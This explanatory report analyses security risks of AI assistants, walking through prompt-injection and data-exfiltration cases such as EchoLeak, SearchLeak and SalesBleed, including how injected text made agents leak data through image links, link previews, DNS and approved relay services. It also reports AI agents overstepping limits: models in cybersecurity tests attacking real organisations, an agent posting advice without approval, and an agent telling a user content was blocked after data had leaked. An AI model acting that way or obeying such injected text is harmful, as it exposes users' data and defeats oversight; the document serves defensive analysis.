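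In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put instructions on ordinary objects, such as a paper bag. They tested ten models in simulators and six of those on a ground vehicle with cameras. The attacker knew the name of the AI system but not what the user would ask. Knowing the name probably helped a good deal, since in a small preliminary test, four models followed text that addressed them by the right name and ignored text that used a wrong one.

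Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, took more than 200 indoor photographs with smart glasses and gave them to 12 models. Their printed text instructed the models, for example, to say the way ahead was flat when there were stairs. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o, which both teams tested on real camera images, and for Qwen3-VL-235B, the most vulnerable model in the smart-glasses study.

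| Condition | GPT-4o, vehicle (Ling and colleagues) | GPT-4o, glasses (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-235B, glasses (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 93% | 26.2% | 66.7% |
| 2 m away | 91% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.5 m away | Not tested | 0% | 28.6% |
| 5 m away | 36% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Straight on | 93% | 15.2% | 61.2% |
| 45° to the side | 69% | 10.7% | 51.8% |
| 60° to the side | 12% | Not tested | Not tested |
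| Day or bright light | 98% | 17.9% | 55.4% |
| Night or dim light | 95% | 12.5% | 48.2% |

Distance had a large effect in both studies, and lighting had little. Ling and colleagues call their attack "highly robust" to changes in viewpoint, but at 60° it succeeded in only 3% to 31% of trials on the vehicle, depending on the model.

The two results for GPT-4o differ widely, partly because the teams measured success differently. Ling and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's chosen word, which would include one that merely quoted the sign. Li and colleagues counted an answer only if it served the attacker's aim. In a test of directions, for instance, they didn't count a wrong answer if the model said it came from the sign. The tasks also differed, and the attack in the glasses study did not rely on knowing the system's name.

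None of these studies used a real surveillance system. Security cameras often hang high on a wall, several metres from the people they film, so a sheet of paper takes up little of the picture. Suppose one of the hospital's cameras covers an area 6 metres wide and 3.4 metres high, or about 20 square metres. An A4 sheet, at about 0.06 square metres, would fill about 0.3% of the frame. In the simulators used by Ling and colleagues, the success rate had already fallen to between 0% and 38% when the object carrying the text filled 3% of the frame. A poster, a sharper camera or software that zooms in would make the attack more likely to succeed.

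Doorbell and intercom cameras are easier targets because visitors stand right in front of them. Some already use AI to describe what they film. Google's Gemini for Home, for example, writes descriptions of events that Nest cameras and doorbells record, such as a dog digging in the garden (*Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*). The results at one metre are probably more relevant to a doorbell than to a camera in a hospital corridor, although none of these studies tested a doorbell.

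Blocking out all text in the picture was the most effective defence Ling and colleagues tried, but it would also remove room numbers, warning signs and the names on delivery vans, which guards may need.

### A false summary at the hospital

An intruder can exploit an assistant even if it has no tools for taking action. In LevelBlue's demonstrations, text planted in a web request and in failed sign-ins caused three models to give false source addresses in their summaries. One also replaced the computer's name with that of a payroll workstation. LevelBlue published only a few examples and did not name the models, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

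Suppose the hospital removes the assistant's ability to open tickets and unlock doors, and lets it read computer sign-in records. An intruder in the loading-bay office starts guessing passwords for the server that controls the doors. They add text to the username that tells any AI system summarising the log to name the payroll office as the source of the attempts and to leave the change out of the summary.

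A guard asks the assistant whether anything unusual has happened in the past hour. It answers that someone in the payroll office on the fourth floor has failed to sign in 43 times. The guard sends a colleague upstairs, and for ten minutes nobody watches the loading bay. The assistant has read only records it was allowed to read. The log still has the right computer name, but the guard hasn't opened the log. If the guard copies the answer into the shift report, the day staff may take away the payroll computer for examination instead of the one in the loading bay.

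The intruder might do better by getting the assistant to leave out the sign-ins. The colleague would begin to doubt a false lead on finding the payroll office empty, but an omission gives nobody a reason to investigate. Limiting the assistant's permissions doesn't solve either problem. Nakajima found that a more restricted account would prevent the forensic assistant from running an intruder's commands, but would not by itself stop it from hiding evidence or blaming harmless programs.

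### Whether human review would catch it

The assistant only advises, and the trained person who makes the decision can catch a false summary by comparing it with the original records. The guard would need only a few seconds to open one of the 43 entries and see that the computer was in the loading bay. The strange username would also be a strong clue that someone had tampered with the answer.

But people use summaries because they don't have time to read the records. The Emerging Evaluations Project distinguishes human review "in name" from review "in practice", and warns that analysts who must approve summaries quickly may review them only in name. Suppose the guards open the original records whenever a summary reports a problem, and for one in 20 of the summaries that report none. They will check every false lead, but they will miss an omission 95% of the time.

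Nakajima recommends that reviewers use a checklist to confirm that the answer has the right format, contains no suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. A false report that nothing is wrong can pass all three checks. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the fields that support any verdict that an event is harmless. This would help a reviewer test the verdict, but it would not reveal events left out of the summary.

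The hospital could address omissions by having an ordinary program count failed sign-ins at each computer and display the totals beside the summary. Text in a username can't change those totals, so the guard would see 43 failed sign-ins in the loading bay even if the assistant reported nothing unusual. This works only for events that someone has thought to count.

For cameras, the equivalent is to show the picture beside the description. A guard who looks at it will probably notice a large printed instruction in English. A guard could more easily miss the Chinese and German text that Li and colleagues also tested, or their fluorescent ink, which appears only under ultraviolet light.

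## How manipulated assistants leak data

An attacker who gets instructions into an assistant can make it give false answers, but to steal data, the attacker must also be able to collect it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make this theft possible: the assistant can reach private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data. Willison calls this last ability exfiltration, which means moving data to where an unauthorised person can collect it.

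An attacker can steal data by manipulating an assistant only if the assistant has access to private data, reads content the attacker can influence, and produces output that can reach the attacker. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing, though an injection could still make the assistant do damage. An assistant that reads nothing an attacker can influence may still leak data through a bug, as Asana's connector did, but an outsider can't tell it what to look for. If none of its output can reach the attacker, the data stays on the user's screen. The attacker could still make the assistant show a guard a false summary, so removing the third condition does little beyond keeping the data secret.

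These conditions make theft possible but not certain, because the model also has to obey the attacker's instructions. Willison wrote in 2025 that an attacker could "easily trick" an agent that met all three, but newer models are harder to trick. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode where software approves most actions. Willison reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. However, the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and attempts within the same scenario probably tend to fail together. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent trials, the result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation.

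### Two assistants that seem safe

Suppose the hospital cuts its assistant off from the internet. An outsider's email gets the assistant to end its next answer with a link to the outsider's website, with the names of the night staff in the link's address. When the guard clicks the link, the guard's browser sends the address, including the names, to the outsider's server. The data leaks even though the assistant never connected to the internet, so the third condition has to cover every program and person that handles the assistant's output.

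It is harder to judge whether an assistant that can write only to a shared document can leak data, because that depends on who can open the document. If the lock contractor can open it, the contractor can read whatever the assistant wrote there, and no unusual network traffic reveals the leak. Data can leak through the hospital's maintenance tickets in the same way, since an outside firm reads them. The site-security assistant therefore meets all three conditions, even though it cannot send email or browse the web.

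Even if only staff can open the document, it may still leak data when one of them does. Willison describes a similar flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its user's own inbox without approval. The emails could include images stored on outside websites, and opening such an email sent a request to those sites. The request could carry links that let anyone download the user's files without signing in.

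### The outgoing channels

A link can leak data even if nobody clicks it, because many messaging programs fetch a preview of any link in a message, and the fetch sends the link's full address to the website. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* notes that Slack, the workplace messaging service, does this by default for messages from both people and apps. Slack's servers make the request, so restrictions in the user's browser don't apply. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports tests in which Microsoft Teams leaked data this way with agents built in Copilot Studio, and Slack did so with certain bots.

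Images are the best-known channel for leaking data. Many chat programs display a model's text as a formatted page, so a short piece of markup in the text can make the browser fetch an image. If the image's address contains stolen data, the attacker's server records the address even if there is no image to return. Zenity, a security company, points to a demonstration against Bing's assistant in June 2023 and says the technique still works. Willison's list of cases starts with ChatGPT in April 2023.

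Looking up a website's name can leak data before any page or image loads. To contact a site, a browser first asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for the site's numeric address. The owner of a domain can run the server that answers these requests. An attacker can therefore get a manipulated assistant to put stolen data at the front of a name in that domain, then read the data from the lookup, even if a firewall blocks the connection that follows. Each part of a name holds at most 63 characters, which is enough for a security code but awkward for a long document.

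Manipulated assistants can leak data most directly through tools that send messages. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an agent that emailed customer records to an attacker. Tools built for other purposes can also leak data. The agent in Notion, a note-taking and document product, had a web search tool that accepted full web addresses as search terms, so a search could send out any data contained in the address.

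Restricting an assistant to approved destinations doesn't prevent leaks if the attacker can read data sent to one of them. According to Willison, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's service for developers. The security company PromptArmor got the agent to upload the user's files there with the attacker's account key, so the files went to the attacker's account.

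An assistant can leak data even when it can only choose between fixed options. Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude blocked addresses that the model had put together, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out facts about its user by following the links one at a time. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. A choice among N links reveals up to log₂ N bits of information, or about 4.7 bits for 26 letters. Leaking a six-digit security code would take six choices among ten links.

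### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out its user's private data. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published material. The attack had to get past three separate protections.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise injections, but the email was worded as a request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through. The email also told Copilot, supposedly for compliance reasons, not to mention the email in any answer. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email along with internal files. The attack is "zero-click" because the employee never had to open the email or click anything in the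 answer. Copilot could have ignored mail from unknown outside senders when answering questions about internal projects. That would have stopped the attack at this point, but Copilot would also have missed some genuine messages from clients.

Copilot then put the most sensitive details it could find into the address of a link in its answer. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links, but it caught only those written the usual way in Markdown, a formatting code. It missed a second form, which puts a label in the text and the address further down. A better check would have converted the answer into a finished page and then removed every address outside an approved list. At this stage, the data would leak only if the employee clicked the link.

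The attacker had Copilot write the address as an image, which the browser would request automatically, without a click. A ban on outside images would have stopped this. Microsoft instead had a content security policy, a list of the domains from which a web page may load material. The policy blocked the attacker's server.

But the list of approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched previews of any web address it received. The attacker's image pointed to this service and gave it the attacker's address, with the stolen data inside. The browser allowed the request because the domain was approved, and Teams then sent the data to the attacker. The preview service was a confused deputy, since it used its approved status on behalf of an attacker who had none. Microsoft could have blocked the attack by removing the service from the list, or by having it fetch only addresses that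 Microsoft's own software had signed.

Reddy and Gujral rate eight kinds of defence against these steps. They expect strict control of what the page may load to stop the automatic leak, and labels on outside text to fail against it. They present these ratings as test results in a note, but say in the limitations section that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are best read as informed judgements.

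Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft reportedly also added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. The company said it had no evidence of real attacks, and no customer is known to have lost data. However, the lack of customer reports is weak evidence, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image.

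### SearchLeak

A year later, researchers at the data security company Varonis got data out of Copilot's business search in much the same way. Their *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a link to Microsoft's own website, so phishing filters have no suspicious domain to catch. The link opens the search page with a query already filled in, and Copilot follows the query as an instruction. It searches the victim's email and puts a message's subject line, where sign-in codes often appear, into the address of an image.

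Microsoft's software turned any markup in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image before the protection took effect. The content security policy again blocked unknown servers, and again an approved Microsoft service relayed the data, this time Bing's image search, which fetches any image whose address it receives. Varonis points out that this kind of relay has been a known weakness in web software for more than a decade.

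SearchLeak's instructions came through the box meant for the user's own request, whereas EchoLeak's came in an email, which Copilot could have marked as outside content or left out. A rule against trusting outside email would therefore not have stopped SearchLeak. Copilot needed to check whether the user had really written the query. Varonis had already used the same entry point in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it worked on the business version too. SearchLeak required one click, which makes it somewhat harder to carry out than EchoLeak.

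Microsoft fixed the flaw, registered it as CVE-2026-42824 and rated it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that its numerical scores were below the critical range, at 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Varonis demonstrated stealing an email's subject line and argues that the same method could reach files, calendars and meeting notes, because Copilot searches with all of the user's permissions.

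### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce agents read and act on those records. Many Salesforce customers have a form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites, which saves what a visitor types as a record of a possible customer, or lead. In September 2025, Noma Security showed that instructions typed into the form could make an agent send out other leads' email addresses in an image URL. The head of Aim Security's research team told The Hacker News (2025) that this attack, ForcedLeak, was a variant of EchoLeak.

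According to Willison (2025), ForcedLeak worked because Salesforce's content security policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the policy and added a control called Trusted URLs, which removes any address outside an approved list from an agent's answers. PromptArmor called this kind of filtering "a powerful defense", since an image or link can't carry data to an attacker once its address is removed.

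SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026, started from the same form and got past that defence. Trusted URLs mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, according to the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026). An employee only had to ask Agentforce to process the new lead. The agent could then look up company names, deal sizes and email addresses in other records and put them into an image address. Agentforce sometimes told the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already leaked.

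Poireault (2026) says in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the data left through DNS, while Antipov describes a browser requesting an image. Both may be right, because a browser usually has to look up a domain in DNS before loading an image from it.

Zenity also found a way to leak data through Slack's link previews, again without a click. In a separate attack, Agentforce could post replies in Slack discussions without asking the employee or clearly showing who had prompted the replies. An outsider could use this to place phishing messages inside the company. The planted lead stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger the instructions.

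Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. It confirmed on 19 August, according to Antipov (Poireault says 18 August), that Trusted URLs had been fixed. It confirmed the last fix on 21 September, 16 weeks after the report. Agentforce now asks for the user's approval by default before risky actions in Slack. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report, found no CVE identifier for SalesBleed and no sign in public documents that anyone had exploited it.

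The approval step may help less than it seems. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its programming agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. People who approve many routine requests tend to stop reading them, though Salesforce users might be more careful about a message that will appear under their name.

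### Progress or a design fault

The record of patches gives some reason for hope. Willison found that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the leaks reported between 2023 and mid-2025, usually by closing the channel through which data left. Attacks have also become harder. Early ones often needed little more than an image address, while EchoLeak had to defeat three protections and SearchLeak needed three bugs at once. Researchers found all of these flaws and reported them to the vendors before publishing. The growing number of reports doesn't by itself show that the problem is getting worse, because there are more assistants to attack and more people testing them.

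The similarity of the flaws counts against the vendors. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both got in through Salesforce's public form, and SalesBleed defeated the control that Salesforce had added after ForcedLeak. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records a case between the two, in which Capsule Security extracted data through public forms from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In 2025, Microsoft's approved list included a relay (a service that fetches any address it receives), and in 2026 it included another. The obvious next step after EchoLeak was to search the list for other relays, but Bing's image search was still on it a year later.

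These similarities point to a design fault. In each product, the model reads a stranger's text together with private records, then writes addresses that other software acts on. The patches mostly fix the software that checks those addresses and leave the rest of the design unchanged. Zenity similarly warned Salesforce's customers, in a report quoted by Poireault, that any agent built this way "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

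Closing the channel through which data leaks is still a better use of effort than trying to catch every injection. If a filter misses 1% of injections and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An error in a list of approved addresses is an ordinary bug that a programmer can fix completely. Updating Trusted URLs to recognise one more odd domain ending leaves other oddities for someone to find, whereas Anthropic's ban on following links from fetched pages removed a whole route for leaking data.

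Vendors still allow outside images and working links in answers, despite the risk, partly because people like them. The hospital's guards have little use for pictures from outside websites. If the assistant's chat window never loaded them, the image-based leaks in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and SalesBleed would fail at the hospital. It would still have to decide what the assistant may write in a maintenance ticket.

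## Misconfiguration and configuration governance

A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a working product less protected than its operator intends or should intend. For example, a chat window usually has a setting that controls whether it loads outside images, and a hospital that blocks them loses that protection if somebody changes the setting back. The definition also covers poor choices made on purpose, such as when the hospital's installers gave the assistant one account that could read every mailbox.

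In a code fault, the settings are correct but the software fails to obey them, as when Copilot summarised confidential emails in early 2026. In a design flaw, the software works as designed, but the design is unsafe, as with assistants that always read strangers' emails together with private records. An operator can fix a misconfiguration by changing a setting. A code fault needs new code, and a design flaw usually lasts until the vendor removes or rebuilds a feature.

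Vendors control some settings themselves. The misconfiguration behind ForcedLeak was an expired domain on Salesforce's own allowlist, so customers depended on Salesforce to find it.

### Settings that matter for an AI assistant

The table gives a careless and a safer value for each of the main settings of the hospital's assistant.

| Setting | Careless value | Safer value |
|---|---|---|
| Network exposure | Any computer on the internet can reach the assistant's servers | Only the hospital's network can reach them |
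| Login | One password for all guards | A separate sign-in for each person, with a second check |
| Connectors enabled | Everything the installers tried out | Only those that current tasks need |
| Scope and lifetime of credentials | Reads every mailbox and never expires | Reads the repair notices and expires after a day |
| Approval mode | Door unlocking on "always allow" | A person approves each unlocking |
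| Memory | One store of notes for all users, kept indefinitely | A separate store for each user, cleared regularly |
| Logging and retention | No record of tool calls, and video kept for years | A record of every tool call, and a deletion date for all data |

Memory here means text that an assistant saves in one conversation and reads in later ones. If an outsider's email adds a false instruction to a shared memory, the instruction could affect guards who never saw the email. Keeping old records helps investigators but also gives an intruder more to take.

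GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials in code, describes common mistakes with connectors, including storing passwords in configuration files, giving a connector administrator rights to a database it only needs to read, and reusing one configuration across several projects or colleagues. Reuse can spread the other two mistakes, because any password or excessive rights in the file are copied with it.

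### Flock's open cameras

Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers for police, also sells Condor cameras, which turn, tilt and zoom to follow people. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that Flock had left live video and administrator control panels for at least 60 Condor cameras open to the internet. Without a username or password, anyone could watch the video, download the past 30 days of recordings, change settings, read log files and run diagnostics.

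Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist, discovered the exposure and shared it with the security researcher Jon Gaines. They found many of the cameras through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, without breaking into anything. A 404 Media reporter then stood in front of two cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself on his phone. Another camera, beside a bike path in Georgia, zoomed in on a rollerblader closely enough to show what he was watching on his phone.

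Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) says that a debug interface meant only for troubleshooting was temporarily reachable from the internet on "a very small number" of devices. According to an email to police departments that WPTV obtained through a records request (*Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*), the cameras were part of routine testing with mobile phone carriers. This is a plausible cause, since engineers often relax protections during a test and may forget to restore them.

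The accounts conflict over what visitors to the interface could do. Flock says they could not control the cameras, 404 Media says they could change settings, and WPTV says they could delete video. Flock may mean only that nobody could turn or zoom the cameras. 404 Media's account is more detailed, but the reporter's visit to Bakersfield confirmed only that strangers could watch.

Flock also says the video was comparable to what people can see from a public road, but a passer-by can't watch recordings from the past month. Jordan told WPTV that the recordings could reveal, for example, that a particular woman walks alone on a forest trail at seven in the evening.

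The police who used the cameras did not necessarily know about the problem. The Gazette reported that police in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, heard about it from Flock.

### Verkada's support server

An earlier breach at Verkada, which sells cameras and door systems, also began with a tool for its own staff. According to Verkada's *Summary* of the March 2021 incident, its support team used a server for routine jobs, such as adjusting the exposure on a customer's cameras. A misconfiguration left the server open to the internet. The intruders used an administrator's credentials stored on it to sign in to a support website, where they could act as if they were customers.

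One of the intruders told CBS News that the group scanned the internet broadly for weaknesses and that "this one was easy." The people who found the opening at Flock were also searching broadly, so a company can't assume its servers will go unnoticed just because nobody has a reason to look for them.

The intruders viewed video or images from 97 Verkada customers, fewer than 2% of the total, and may have obtained badge credentials from eight customers. They also ran 15 searches for images of people with People Analytics, Verkada's AI tool that helps guards find people on camera. Verkada's worst-case estimate is that they accessed 4,530 cameras, but its logs were too limited to establish how much live video they watched.

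The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) gives a much larger number, more than 150,000 live cameras, because it counts all those the intruders could have opened. The smaller figure reflects only what these intruders did in about a day, so the larger one better describes the danger of the setting.

According to the complaint, Verkada had several warnings before the March 2021 breach. In December 2020, an employee failed to restore a server's original security settings, and an attacker used the server to launch attacks on others. Verkada found out more than two weeks later, when Amazon, which hosted its systems, noticed the activity. The firm that investigated told Verkada about misconfigured servers and a lack of central logging. In February 2021, another firm reported serious gaps. The March breach followed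 a careless server update, and Verkada learned of it from a media outlet that the intruder had contacted.

Verkada settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying these allegations. The Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) requires it to run a security programme for 20 years. A qualified employee must be responsible for the programme, and new components may not reach personal data until they meet written configuration standards. Verkada must list its equipment and software, review who has access, scan its networks for weaknesses every four months, and have outsiders assess the programme every two years. The settlement included no fine for the security failures. Verkada did pay a $2.95 million penalty, but the FTC, the US consumer protection agency that referred the case, says this was for marketing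 emails.

### Passwords in files that agents read

Coding assistants are agents that read and change a programmer's files, which often include passwords. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, describes one that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables on the PC and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions, the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing passwords for systems in everyday use and credentials for personnel systems.

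The assistant's output acknowledged the leak, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of the cause. The assistant had also failed to follow earlier warnings. A setting that blocks an agent's access to the file applies in every session, while a correction given in one session may have no effect on the next.

Roleke planted realistic fake passwords and keys in six software projects and recorded everything that coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, sent to the companies running their models. When asked to look around and help set up the project, every agent sent at least one planted secret from each project on every run. The request gave the agents an obvious reason to open configuration files, so the result may not hold for other tasks. Sending a password to an AI company is also less serious than publishing it, although the password's owner may not have agreed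 to either.

GitGuardian recommends keeping credentials in a secrets manager, a program that stores them and controls their use. The configuration file then contains only a reference to the password. An agent that reads the whole file learns where the password is kept, but can retrieve it only if its own permissions allow.

Approval settings can expose passwords too. Claude Code asks before it runs certain commands, and if the user chooses "don't ask again", it saves the approved command in a settings file. Any password in the command is saved as well, and a programmer may later publish the file with the rest of the project. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro searched the code-sharing site GitHub for such files and found 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 public projects. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking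 Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives a slightly smaller total, with 1,122 in local settings files and 1,160 in shared settings, chat transcripts and the projects' histories.

Secrets also leak through the configuration files of connectors. Stocks reports in *29 Million Secrets Leaked on GitHub Last Year* that a GitGuardian study of public GitHub projects found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million new secrets in the study. The study also found that code changes made with AI leaked secrets about twice as often as those made by people alone, though the people and projects that use AI may differ in other ways.

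Some of these leaks would probably not have happened without an agent. Radware's *The New .env* examined the files in which programmers write instructions for agents. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a credential through such a file, the credential appeared nowhere else in the documentation. Agents have also published material themselves. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

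All these studies counted leaks in published files, which is easier than counting agent or connector servers that are open to strangers. Shodan can list servers that respond, but some will require a login, and others will be decoys or contain only test data. A researcher often can't tell which are dangerous without entering someone else's system. A count of responding servers would therefore overstate the number that expose sensitive data, and it would also miss any that the scan didn't recognise.

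### An agent's advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it, and the agent posted its advice without approval, according to The Information, which saw an internal incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and staff could then open sensitive company and user data without authorisation. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) puts the exposure at almost two hours, and ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* at more than two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

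According to Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*, a Meta spokesperson said that the agent took no technical action beyond posting inaccurate guidance, and that a person then made the change. By this account, the agent did not open the data itself, although the word "rogue" suggests that it did. The Information likewise describes the post as the agent's unapproved action. Meta also said that "no user data was mishandled", which describes what employees did with the data but not how many of them could have read it.

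Tighter limits on the agent's access to data would not have prevented this exposure, because the employee already had permission to change the setting. A second engineer might have caught the mistake before the change took effect. After the change, Meta could also have tried to open the data from an ordinary employee's account, which would have revealed the problem within minutes.

Data collected to build AI systems needs the same checks. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that Meta left data from employees' laptops open to anyone inside the company. The data, which Meta was collecting to train AI models, apparently included keystrokes and screen contents. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

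### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computers by asking them to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such tests in an environment provided by an outside firm, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude could reach the internet without either company knowing.

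Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

Anthropic found these incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models. The review missed some runs that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. This incident, the earliest known, happened in January, about six months before Anthropic discovered the problem. An accurate list of tests with internet access would have shortened the search.

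Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and verify the block before every evaluation. Prompts should also tell the model "You should not access the internet", or something similar, rather than claim that it has no access, because the instruction still applies if a misconfiguration leaves access open.

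The misconfiguration was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

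A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute supports the September view. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in this test too. Checking the setting against the testers' intention would have found no error.

### A working cycle for the hospital

Configuration governance determines who sets, approves, records, checks and retires a system's settings. The Verkada order contains many of the necessary parts. At the hospital, these parts would form a cycle that starts with an inventory and restarts whenever something changes.

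The inventory lists every connector, account, credential and important setting the assistant uses. It must also cover test copies and the tools vendors use for support. Flock's exposed cameras were in testing and Verkada's server was a support tool, so a list of finished products could easily omit both.

Each entry needs a named owner who understands what the setting is for. The head of security could own door unlocking, and the facilities manager could own access to repair notices. An IT technician can change either setting but may not know whether guards need to unlock the loading bay at night. The hospital has to name a new owner before it closes a departing owner's account.

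By default, new connectors cannot be reached from the internet, have read-only permission, and need human approval for any action. The owner can relax these settings for a stated reason. Someone other than the requester approves the change, and the record shows the old value, the new value and the date the change ends. If a guard needs a door opened at once in an emergency, the hospital could allow the change first and review it the next morning.

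Live settings can gradually move away from the approved ones, which engineers call drift. A program can compare the two and alert the owner to any difference. If the hospital checks every T days and a bad change is equally likely at any time, the setting stays wrong for an average of T/2 days before the next check. On average, that is about 15 days with monthly checks or 12 hours with nightly checks, plus the time needed to fix the setting in either case.

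This comparison can't find a setting that was wrong when the owner approved it, or one that the software ignores, so the hospital also needs to test how the system behaves. A member of staff could check that they can't open a camera feed from home without signing in, or get the assistant to unlock a test door without approval.

Access that expires automatically limits the damage when everyone forgets to revoke it. If the installer's "always allow" setting had ended at six o'clock on the day of the demonstration, nobody would have needed to remember to turn it off. The same applies to credentials. According to a Verizon report cited by Sonar, a software company, the median time to deal with a secret leaked in a public code project was 94 days. A credential that lasts one day would usually have stopped working long before then. Expiry can also interrupt a service that people need, so owners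 should get a warning first, and guards must be able to open doors without the assistant.

The cycle takes staff time, and people will look for ways around it if every small change needs a meeting. The hospital could require the full cycle for changes that affect doors, mailboxes and camera feeds, and let one person change the wording of the assistant's greeting.

### Operators or unsafe defaults

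Operators deserve blame for some misconfigurations because they know things that vendors don't. The maker of a hospital's AI assistant can't tell which mailbox contains disciplinary cases or which door leads to the pharmacy. Customers can also turn off safe settings that the vendor supplied.

But it is unrealistic to expect every operator to be an expert. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports on exposed apps that people had built by describing them to an AI tool. One, made for a hospital, contained summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. A researcher told Axios, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security." Experts make these mistakes too. The security consultant behind ironPeak found database passwords in a project's history, in a file of commands that an AI tool had saved.

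In the Flock and Verkada cases, the vendors controlled the settings that failed, so it makes little sense to blame their customers. The Department of Justice alleged that Verkada's customers had no way of knowing about its security failures. About 80% of those customers had 500 or fewer employees, and Verkada marketed its cameras as needing little setup. A small clinic, for example, could hardly have inspected Verkada's support server. The legal duties of vendors and operators are a separate question.

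Where customers do control the setting, the number who make the same mistake can indicate whether the product's design is at fault. One feature led to secrets appearing in nearly 2,000 public projects, so the feature is probably the main problem. Claude Code could remove passwords from the commands it saves or store those commands outside the project folder. Either change would protect people who never read a warning.

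By contrast, the hospital is mainly responsible for its door setting, because the product could require approval for each unlocking and the installer turned that protection off. The vendor could still have made "always allow" expire after a day unless somebody renewed it.

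## Cascading failures across connected systems

A cascading failure starts in one system and spreads to others that rely on its output or credentials. For example, a false ticket from a hospital's AI assistant could lead a maintenance firm to send a locksmith and so help a thief, even though nobody attacked the firm itself.

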